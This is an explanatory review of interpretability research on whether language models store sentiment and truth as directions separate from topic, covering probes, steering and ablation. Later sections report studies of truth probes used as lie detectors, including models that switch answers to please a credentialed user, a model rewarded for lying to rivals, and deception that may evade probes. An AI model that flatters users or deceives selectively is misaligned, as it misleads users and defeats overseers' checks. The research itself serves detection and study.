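# Are evaluative attitudes represented separately from topics inside language models?

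## What it means to store an attitude apart from its subject

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Good predictions depend on what the text is about, and often also on whether it treats that subject as good or bad. For example, "I love this cheese" and "I hate this cheese" are likely to be followed by different sentences. Researchers have tried to find out how a model stores these two kinds of information by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. When a model processes "I love this cheese" and then "I hate this war", it might use a single good-or-bad quantity that is high for the cheese and low for the war. Or it might use one pattern for cheese that somebody loves and an unrelated pattern for war that somebody hates.

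The topic of a text is what it is about, regardless of whether that thing is good or bad. An evaluative attitude represents something as good or bad, true or false, right or wrong, wanted or unwanted, and its valence is whether it is positive or negative. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with ice cream, which a model may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation).

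If a model represents its attitudes toward all topics with one quantity, a researcher using its internal representations to check its values could find that quantity on easy topics and then measure it on topics nobody had thought to test. This would not work if each topic had its own quantity, because a measurement on one topic would carry no information about the others. Neuroscientists ask a similar question about the brain. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* reports that most studies point to a "common currency" for valuing quite different things, though a few recent ones have found value signals specific to one stimulus or one sense.

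### Activations, directions and probes

A model takes in text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied two Llama models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, and this vector has 3,072 numbers in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds its results to the vector it received instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream.

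An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products measures how far the activation lies along the direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so this sum often measures how strongly a concept is present. The idea owes much to earlier work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

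The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that fails can be excluded from the "some". The survey recommends tying every such claim to one model, one place in the model, one property and one set of texts. This advice applies to valence too, since the claim that models have a good-or-bad direction is too vague to test until it specifies the model, the layer and the sense of good or bad.

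There are two common ways to find a candidate direction. One is the difference in means, which is the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones. The other is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear predictor that learns a weight for each number in the activation to tell positive examples from negative ones. The learned weights form the candidate direction.

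Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of a small GPT-2 model. The directions they found using the difference in means and a probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.005 with either. Random directions in a space this large are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 between two attitude directions can reflect a real relation, even though it would look weak in three dimensions.

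Two further operations change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation to see how the output changes. Ablation removes part of the activation, such as its component along a direction, so that the rest of the computation runs without it.

### Three arrangements

A toy model with three dimensions can show what "apart" could mean. The first number is higher when a sentence is about cheese, the second is higher when it is about war, and the third is valence. Four sentences express liking for cheese, dislike of cheese, liking for war, and dislike of war. The table gives each sentence's activation under three arrangements. The difference for a topic is the activation for the liking sentence minus the activation for the dislike sentence.

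| | Separate | Fused | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, liked | (3, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 1) |
| Cheese, disliked | (3, 0, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −1) |
| War, liked | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 1) |
| War, disliked | (0, 3, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Difference for cheese | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Difference for war | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Cosine of the two differences | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

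In the separate arrangement, the step from dislike to like is the same for every topic. In the fused arrangement, liking and disliking cheese differ only in the cheese number, and that difference has nothing in common with the one for war. In the mixed arrangement, each difference between like and dislike has a squared length of 2² + 2² = 8, of which 4 lies on the valence axis. Half of the squared length is therefore shared across topics, and the other half is specific to the topic.

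Suppose a researcher trains a probe on cheese alone, in the mixed arrangement. The probe's direction is (2, 0, 2), which gives the two cheese sentences scores of 10 and 2, and the two war sentences scores of 2 and −2. The liked war sentence still scores higher, although the probe was trained on no sentences about war. The cut-off would need adjusting, because a cut-off of 6, halfway between the cheese scores, puts both war sentences on the negative side. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On that measure the transfer is perfect, even though half of the difference between the two cheese sentences is specific to the topic. Successful transfer therefore shows that something is shared between topics, but not that the attitude is fully separate from them.

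Failure to transfer to a new topic is not decisive either, because a probe can fail even when the topics share an attitude direction. Suppose that praise of cheese also lowers the war number, so that the cheese difference becomes (2, −2, 2). Its cosine with the war difference (0, 2, 2) is zero, and a probe trained on cheese gives both war sentences the same score. Yet the third number alone still separates like from dislike on both topics. The probe combined the shared direction with the effect of cheese praise on the war number, and the two cancelled on the war sentences. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that truth directions of every degree of generality can coexist in one model, and that a probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of them.

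In the fused arrangement, training on both topics at once does not solve this problem. It produces the direction (1, 1, 0), which scores both liked sentences at 4 and both disliked ones at 2. This direction is the sum of two topic-specific directions, so although it looks like a general valence direction, it would score zero on a third topic with its own axis. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the general truth direction they found by training on many subjects together is also a sum of this kind.

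Ying and colleagues also found that plain cosine can mislead. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and barely at all along most others. In their data, fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Two probes can therefore differ across thousands of dimensions where activations barely vary, and so have a low cosine, yet classify every sentence the same way. When each dimension was weighted by how much the data varied along it, the cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's subject, compared with 56% for plain cosine.

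### Three tests

Since no single number settles which arrangement a model has, the stronger studies combine several kinds of evidence.

**Transfer to new topics.** This test applies a probe trained on some topics to topics that were absent from its training, rather than to new sentences about the old ones. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, made this distinction precise for brains. They recorded neurons in monkeys during a task whose rules switched without warning between two contexts. Shortly after a picture appeared, a linear decoder trained on every type of trial could tell the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. On types of trial left out of its training, the decoder did no better than chance. The neurons therefore encoded context differently for each type of trial, much like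 the fused arrangement. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract only if it passes this harder test. They also measure how nearly parallel the directions from different conditions are, which is the comparison in the last row of the table.

One way to separate attitude from topic is to keep the topic fixed and change the attitude. The activation along a direction that detects cheese should stay about the same whether a sentence praises or criticizes cheese, while the activation along a valence direction should change from positive to negative. Negation is a useful test because the loaded word remains in the sentence. Tigges and colleagues found that in "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts on the negative side of their sentiment direction in the early layers and moves to the positive side some layers later. Gilg and colleagues ran a similar test on the model's own choices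 by putting an instruction such as "you adore cheese", or its negation, in the prompt. The score of cheese-related tasks moved along with the model's readiness to pick them.

**Selective intervention** tests whether the attitude inside a model can be changed without changing the topic. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate the properties a model represents, requires that changing a feature change the property it encodes and leave the other properties alone. In the separate arrangement, changing the third number of the liked-cheese activation from 1 to −1 produces exactly the disliked-cheese activation, with the cheese part intact. In the fused arrangement, no such change exists, because the step that turns liked cheese into disliked cheese does not do the same for war. In the mixed arrangement, flipping the sign of the third number of (4, 0, 1) gives (4, 0, −1), which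 matches neither of the cheese sentences. *RAVEL* points out that most conceivable interventions put a model into states that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *RAVEL* also allows that two properties may not be fully separable in a given model, and treats that as a finding about the model, not merely a failure of the method.

A direction's performance on one of these tests is a poor predictor of its performance on the others. A probe can transfer to new topics even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, and steering hard enough along a direction can change the output even if that direction means little.

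### Ordinary text and unused information

Running these tests on ordinary writing, such as reviews or news stories, can mislead because topic and valence are correlated there. Most writing about cheese is positive, and most writing about war is not. Suppose a researcher collects positive and negative texts without controlling for topic, and ends up comparing liked cheese with disliked war. Even in the fully separate arrangement, the difference in means is then (3, 0, 1) − (0, 3, −1) = (3, −3, 2). Only 4 of its squared length of 22 lies on the valence axis. Disliked cheese scores 7 along this direction and liked war scores −7, so the direction misclassifies both, even though it classifies all the collected texts correctly.

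Writing the examples in pairs helps separate attitude from topic. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, note that positive and negative texts tend to differ in wording, audience and context as well as topic, so they describe each event twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. Subtracting one version from the other removes most of what they share, especially the topic. The result still includes differences that have little to do with good and bad in general, because the two versions use different words, such as "clear message" and "confusing message".

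Even with good pairs, a property can be readable in the activations without affecting anything the model does. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation, whether the model builds a representation from which a linear probe can read the property, from use, whether later layers rely on that representation to produce the output. Barez and colleagues mention that a representation may form without being used if it contains information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In one example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer could still pick out the right answer on 74% of the trials the model had got wrong in one setting, 37 times the rate of guessing.

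A probe can rely on different parts of a model's activations than the model's answers do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of small components and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So a probe that reads valence well on every topic would be evidence for a shared representation, but the model's answers might depend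 on something else.

Ablation can also miss a direction that the model uses. Barez and colleagues warn that if the output stays the same after researchers remove a direction, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer. Researchers should look for the specific change in output that they would expect from the direction's supposed meaning.

### Whose attitude it is

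"I hate this war" expresses the speaker's attitude, which the model processing the sentence need not share. "The attitude in the model" can mean at least three things, and experiments on one don't automatically provide evidence about the others.

The simplest case is the attitude of the text or its author, which most work on sentiment measures. The next is the attitude of a character within the text. Tigges and colleagues used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. A single valence score for the whole passage is no help here, because the model has to track which person holds which attitude.

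Whether a probe finds a direction can depend on whose point of view the researcher uses for the labels. Lee and colleagues describe work on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead had to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, even though the board and the activations were the same. Similarly, a probe for "good" might fail where a probe for "good for the speaker" would succeed.

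The last kind of attitude is the model's own, meaning only the preferences its choices reveal, which need not involve any feeling. Gilg and colleagues offer a model two tasks at a time, record which one it carries out, and use thousands of such choices to estimate a score for each task. They point out that "the model's own" is ambiguous, because a model's preferences depend on its persona, the character it is acting as. The default persona is a helpful assistant. When instructed to play an evil character, the same model makes very different choices, so the preference vector they extract has to be interpreted with the persona in mind.

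Researchers can vary who holds an attitude just as they vary the topic. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) uses 20 insults and threats, aims each at the assistant, a coworker and the user, and compares how far the activations lie along a direction for pain. A direction that only registered painful content would respond about equally to all three. Researchers also need to specify what is being classed as positive or negative. If a user asks for a glowing speech in favour of a war and the model declines to write it, the speech has positive valence but the model's choice is negative, so a researcher who trains a probe on one should not report it as measuring the other.

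## Sentiment: the same events told as good and as bad news

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses. It can differ from stance, because a gloomy text may still support its target. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, tested whether a language model would learn to represent sentiment as a by-product of predicting text. They trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. One of the model's 4,096 units had high values after positive text and low values after negative text. A simple cut-off on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The model wrote praise when the researchers held the neuron at a positive value, and complaints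 when they held it at a negative one. They concluded that this single unit contained almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

That conclusion was too strong. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the neuron and trained a new classifier on the other units. The new classifier was 91.87% accurate on one set of film-review sentences, compared with 91.76% before the deletion. A classifier trained on 100 random neurons was usually better than one trained on the sentiment neuron alone. The model's final state was also very sensitive to the last word. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy to 52%.

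### From one neuron to one direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction instead of a neuron in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They found one using only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. To test whether a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters used this direction, they took film reviews the model had classified correctly and removed the direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the removal eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance.

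Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered sentiment there from the words before it. Tigges and colleagues found the same thing in their stories about people who love or hate parties. In those stories, the model also gathered a character's attitude at the later mention of the character's name. Replacing the information later tokens received from the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as replacing the information they received from the words before the commas (38%).

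Deletion mattered much less for the sentiment neuron than it did here because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier afterward, and it could learn to rely on other traces of sentiment. Tigges and colleagues did not retrain the model, so its later layers had to work with whatever remained. Much can remain, as a test on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, showed. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), a probe read sentiment from that model with an AUROC of 0.909 before a valence direction was removed, and 0.907 after the removal and retraining of the probe.

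The 76% is hard to interpret, though, because Tigges and colleagues compared it with the effect of removing random directions, which usually contain very little of an activation. Removing one is therefore a much smaller disturbance, and it changed the results by less than 1%. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in two small Qwen models, using a seven-dimensional space spanned by emotion vectors (directions for joy, anger and so on). The space contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction. Removing it lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, while removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered it by less than one point. But the emotion space held about 6 times as much of the activation as a random space in one model and 23 times as much in the other.

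Khan and colleagues also scaled down the removal until it changed the activations as much as the random removal did. The extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points in the two models. On film reviews it was about 0.6 points in both, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scaled-down removal left well over half of the emotion component in place, so these figures understate the effect of full removal. Still, the 76% alone is not enough to tell how much of the damage came from losing sentiment and how much from the size of the change.

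Positive and negative film reviews usually discuss different films, and different things about them, so they differ in topic as well as sentiment. And because all the reviews are about films, they can't show whether the same direction works for restaurants or wars. Tigges and colleagues asked whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that the model uses for different tasks.

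A sentiment direction found in one kind of text can work on a very different kind, which suggests that the model represents sentiment in a partly shared way across them. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp et al., 2026) took a direction from literary texts, including 19th-century Danish hymns, and used it to score Facebook posts. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for a direction taken from the Facebook posts. The model used was not a chat model but one that turns whole sentences into vectors. The directions were calculated as differences in means, which assumes that everything unrelated to sentiment averages out to zero, and this may not hold for ordinary text.

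### 221 events with two outcomes each

Du and colleagues used matched pairs of texts, so they did not have to rely on that assumption. They had GPT-4o invent neutral everyday events, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, and give each a good and a bad outcome. In the good version, the restaurant explains the change clearly. In the bad version, customers get a confusing message and have to wait longer.

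GPT-4o then wrote each version in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, giving 3,536 texts of one or two sentences each (221 events × 8 styles × 2 versions). A human annotator checked 80 items and found the event and sentiment correct in all of them.

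Du and colleagues ran the texts through a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For an event *s* in a style *u*, they defined three quantities:

- The **sentiment delta** is the activation for the good version minus the activation for the bad version: Δ(s,u) = h(good) − h(bad).
- The **shared direction** is the sum of all the deltas, scaled to length 1: B = ΣΔ / ‖ΣΔ‖.
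- The **residue** is what is left of a delta after subtracting its component along the shared direction: R(s,u) = Δ(s,u) − (Δ(s,u) · B) B.

They computed B from 155 of the events, chose settings using another 33, and tested it on the remaining 33. The activation h is either the average over all tokens of the text or the activation at its last token, and they reported results for both.

Two of their results seem to contradict each other. When they averaged the deltas of the test events, the average pointed almost exactly along B, with a median cosine similarity between 0.953 and 0.975 depending on the model and the type of style. When they looked at single pairs, B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the typical delta. The residue was 83% to 91% as long as the delta itself. (The residue is perpendicular to B, so by Pythagoras a share of 0.19 leaves a length of √0.81 = 0.90.)

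### Why the averages agree when the pairs do not

A calculation shows how both results can be true. It is an illustration and not one that Du and colleagues made. Suppose every delta has length 1 and B accounts for 0.19 of its squared length. The component along B is then √0.19 ≈ 0.44, which is also the cosine between the delta and B, and the residue has length 0.90. Now average 33 such deltas, and suppose that their residues point in unrelated directions. The component along B is the same in every delta, so it stays at 0.44. The residues mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about 0.90/√33 ≈ 0.16. The cosine between the average delta and B is therefore

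0.44 / √(0.44² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.94.

Du and colleagues tested averages over 132 deltas, from 33 events told in four styles each. If all 132 residues were unrelated, the same calculation would give 0.98. Some are probably related, since four tellings of one event have a lot in common, so we would expect a figure roughly between 0.94 and 0.98. The observed values are in that range.

The high cosine therefore shows that the shared component is real and carries over to new events, but it shows almost nothing about how large that component is in any one text. With 1,000 unrelated pairs, a share of just 2% would still produce a cosine of about 0.98.

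The share of 17% to 30% is far more than chance would give. These activations have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would account for less than a thousandth of the squared length. As in the mixed arrangement, B could rank nearly every pair correctly even though most of each delta lies in other directions. The shared part is smaller here than in the toy example, where it was half.

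### What the residue contains

The residue depends partly on style, so a single sentiment direction does not fully describe how these models store good and bad news. Going from bad news to good news changes the activation somewhat differently in a formal sentence than in a casual one. Du and colleagues tested this by averaging the residues for each style over the training events, then checking whether a residue from a new event was closest to the average for its own style. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the results with shuffled style labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and by 5 to 33 points for audience.

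The averages for four tones differ from one another along at most three dimensions. Du and colleagues removed those three dimensions from the residues of new events and measured how much of the difference between tones remained. They did the same for the four audiences. Between 46% and 64% of the difference remained, depending on the model and the type of style, whereas removing three random dimensions left nearly all of it. They also required that the erasure leave the shared direction intact, but this was guaranteed because the residues are perpendicular to that direction by definition. Because they erased the dimensions from stored activations and not while the model was running, the result shows where the information about style is, but not that the model uses it.

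To test whether Llama uses these directions, they steered it while it wrote. They asked it for a sentence in one tone about a given event with a given good or bad outcome, and added the direction for a different, target tone to its activations. In blind comparisons with unsteered sentences and sentences steered in other directions, GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93.6% of the same pairs. The sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases.

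This is good evidence that tone can change while sentiment stays the same, although the conditions favoured that result. The prompt already specified which outcome to describe, and Du and colleagues had removed any component along B from the direction they added.

The steering direction for formality, for example, came from averaging formal sentences over good and bad news alike and comparing the result with the average of all four tones. That direction represents formality in general. The residue of the sentiment deltas represents how the difference between good and bad news depends on formality. The experiment did not steer with the residue, so it is not evidence that the residue controls tone.

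The experiment provides even less evidence about topic. Subtraction removes what the two versions of an event share, but their differences also depend on the event. The versions of the restaurant story differ in how clear a message is, while those of a story about a film festival may differ in how good the films are. These differences remain in the residue. Du and colleagues sorted the residues by tone and audience but never by event, and their style averages cancel out most of what is specific to one event.

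Much of the residue may well be specific to the event, since the averages over events would not line up so closely with B if the residues had much in common. It is unknown how much of it is tied to the topic and how much to incidental wording. A researcher could use the existing data to check whether the residues of an event's eight deltas resemble each other more than they resemble those of other events. Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o follow a fixed schedule of subject areas when it invented the events, so the same check is possible for broader topics.

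### Reversing the news and keeping the subject

A simpler design keeps the topic fixed and looks at what the model is about to output. For *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of three messages about academic, professional and personal life. In one set, the writer has been accepted into a dream PhD program, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. The email message is the neutral baseline for the other two.

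Venkatesh scored each message by the probability the model assigned to warm next words, such as "congratulations" and "glad", relative to cooler ones, such as "noted" and "sorry". A set of messages counts as a flip if the good news scores above the neutral baseline and the bad news scores below it. Flips occurred in 69% of the sets for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 80% and 85% for Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

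Venkatesh wrongly compares these rates with a chance level of 50%. A flip requires two correct signs, which two independent coin tosses would produce 25% of the time. A model that reacted only to the topic would shift its score in the same direction for both messages and never produce a flip. The results are therefore further above chance than Venkatesh states.

However, the flip test adds little to a simpler result from the same experiment. The table shows that multiplying each model's accuracy on the sign of good news by its accuracy on the sign of bad news gives almost exactly its flip rate.

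| Model | Good news: correct sign | Bad news: correct sign | Product | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

The test rules out a model that recognizes only the topic. It does not establish Venkatesh's conclusion that valence is a separable variable inside the model, because the scores come from the model's output. A model with one internal pattern for acceptance to a PhD program and an unrelated one for a benign biopsy would also pass.

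Venkatesh also ran each model on the neutral message, replaced its activations one layer at a time with those from the good-news or bad-news run, and recorded the layer where this changed the score most. For bad news, that layer was typically 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and for good news, 53% to 66%. He takes this to mean that good and bad are separate processes rather than two ends of one axis. If so, a single valence direction like B would be a misleading summary.

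The evidence for this is shaky. Venkatesh does not make clear whether the "maximum" effect is the largest change in either direction or the largest increase. If it is the largest increase, then for bad news, where the score should fall, the layer with the maximum effect would be the one where the replacement worked worst. He reports that the difference in depth is significant in all three areas of life, but his results for the larger Qwen model give a p-value of 0.069 for professional news.

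Another problem is that steering worked reliably only toward good news. Adding the good-news direction to neutral messages raised the score for 92% to 100% of them. Adding the bad-news direction should have lowered the score, but it had a weak effect in the Qwen models and raised the score in Llama. Venkatesh also suggests a simpler explanation for the results in the early layers, that words such as "rejected" may be easy to recognize without much context.

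Whether good and bad have one direction or two depends partly on the description. Tigges and colleagues found that models also have a direction for emotionally loaded words of either kind. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction, and subtracting it gives a "negative" one, so the same activations fit either account. The answer also depends on the baseline. Lyngbaek and colleagues found that neutral sentences lie to one side of the straight line between the positive and negative averages, so their data form a banana shape. The step from neutral to good is therefore not the exact opposite of the step from neutral to bad, even if a single direction separates good from bad. Venkatesh measured both steps from neutral, while Du and colleagues compared good directly with bad, without neutral texts.

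## Truth: one direction for all subjects or one for each

Treating a claim as true is an attitude that can apply to any subject. "The city of Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" have little in common except that both are true. A model might represent the truth of both with the same quantity, or it might use one quantity for geography and another for arithmetic.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the best-known case for a single truth direction. They computed difference-in-means directions in Llama-2 models from one set of simple statements and tested them on other sets. A direction computed from number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with 97% accuracy. To check whether wording could explain this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on fragments of the same number statements, without any language model. It was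 49% accurate on the Spanish statements, so wording did not explain the transfer.

Other transfers in the same work failed. A direction derived from statements about cities was 75% accurate on negated versions of those statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 70-billion one. A direction derived from "larger than" statements alone was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the smaller model. Garg's wording classifier fell from 99% accuracy on new "larger than" statements to 0% on "smaller than" ones, probably because a statement beginning with a high number is usually true in the first set and false in the second. The Llama direction may have relied on the same clue, which doesn't predict truth when the training data include both sets.

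Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) took probes' failures on negated statements as a sign that nobody had yet found a direction for truth. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists later evidence for this view, including probes' sensitivity to paraphrases and typos. Some researchers concluded that models represent several distinct notions of truth.

### Why negation breaks a truth probe

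Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that these models have two truth-related directions. The first separates true from false in any statement. The second also separates true from false, but its sign flips when the statement contains "not". Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation has a component t·a along the first direction and t·p·b along the second, where a and b are the strengths of the two signals.

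A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions, because p is always 1. If the directions are perpendicular, the difference in means is proportional to (a, b) and gives any statement a score of t(a² + p·b²). For negated statements, the score is t(a² − b²). The probe works on them if a is larger than b, does no better than chance if the two are equal, and ranks true statements below false ones if b is larger.

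All three cases can occur in one model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both signals at every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. The formula predicts a reversal there, and the paper's probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the probes transferred well. Looking only at layer 7 would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from looking only at layer 20.

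Whether a truth probe generalizes also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the choice among four types of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann saw came from the models, not the probes.

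That is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and examined only one layer of each model. For the 8-billion-parameter models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong. A later layer might have given a better result, so some of the apparent difference between models could come from how early the general direction becomes the stronger signal in each.

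### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth instead of the grammar. They gave Llama-3.3-70B true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"), and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements each, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. Some of the false versions change a number or a name instead of simply negating the true statement.

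The ethical items describe an action and add "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Either verdict can be true, depending on the action, so a probe that only detected bad acts would not do well at separating true items from false ones. These items test whether a truth direction extends to ethics, not whether truth and goodness share a direction.

Ying and colleagues also made two datasets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed an answer. They kept cases where the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and paired them with cases where the user had endorsed the model's first answer. For the expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and had it make true and false statements. Because the user expected falsehoods, they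 labelled the true statements as lies.

They measured transfer by AUROC, which here shows how well a probe separates honest from dishonest examples. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data; the one trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on facts about the world. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth.

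### What a failed transfer can mean

Reversing the probe's sign would turn its AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, which is well above chance, so the probe does capture information about truth. The labels may explain the reversal. In the expectation-inverted data, the "honest" examples are the false statements, so a probe that picked up factual truth there would learn it in reverse. A probe that learned only this would score close to 0 on ordinary statements, so a score of 0.28 suggests that it learned a mixture of reversed truth and something specific to the role-play.

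*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a more extreme case of the same problem. A Gemma model learned through rewards to report a fact truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn to follow either one. Such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the fact, which was stated in the prompt. Even so, the first probe's failure did not mean that the truth was missing from the activations.

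The sycophancy result may depend on the labels in another way. Ying and colleagues call these answers lies because they contradict the model's first answers, but the model may have come to represent the professor's answer as true. If so, a truth probe should not flag it as a lie. A confident professor's opinion is some evidence, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident. The results were similar when they kept only cases where the model had been confident, or only cases where its first answer was correct. Such a change is less likely in those cases but still possible.

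Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer between probes does not show that there are separate truth directions. Their main evidence is that one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of truth often fails to find it. The evidence for a general direction is stronger for some datasets than for others. The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind, so its direction could be a sum of separate ones, like the direction (1, 1, 0) in the fused arrangement of cheese and war. Transfer between probes trained on single kinds is evidence that the five ordinary kinds of truth share something. There is much less evidence of this sort for sycophancy, and the joint probe's results cannot make up for it. Ying and colleagues also warn that new types of deception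 may evade even a broadly trained probe.

### Comparing probes by what they do to the data

Another common argument for separate truth directions is that the probes for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, as Azizian and colleagues (2025) reported. Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of probes too, including the pair with an AUROC of 0.99. They relied instead on the cosine weighted by how the data vary, called the Mahalanobis cosine. For two probes with weights **a** and **b** it is

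cos_Σ(**a**, **b**) = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / (√(**a**ᵀΣ**a**) · √(**b**ᵀΣ**b**)).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which shows how much each dimension varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores over the test statements. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between those scores.

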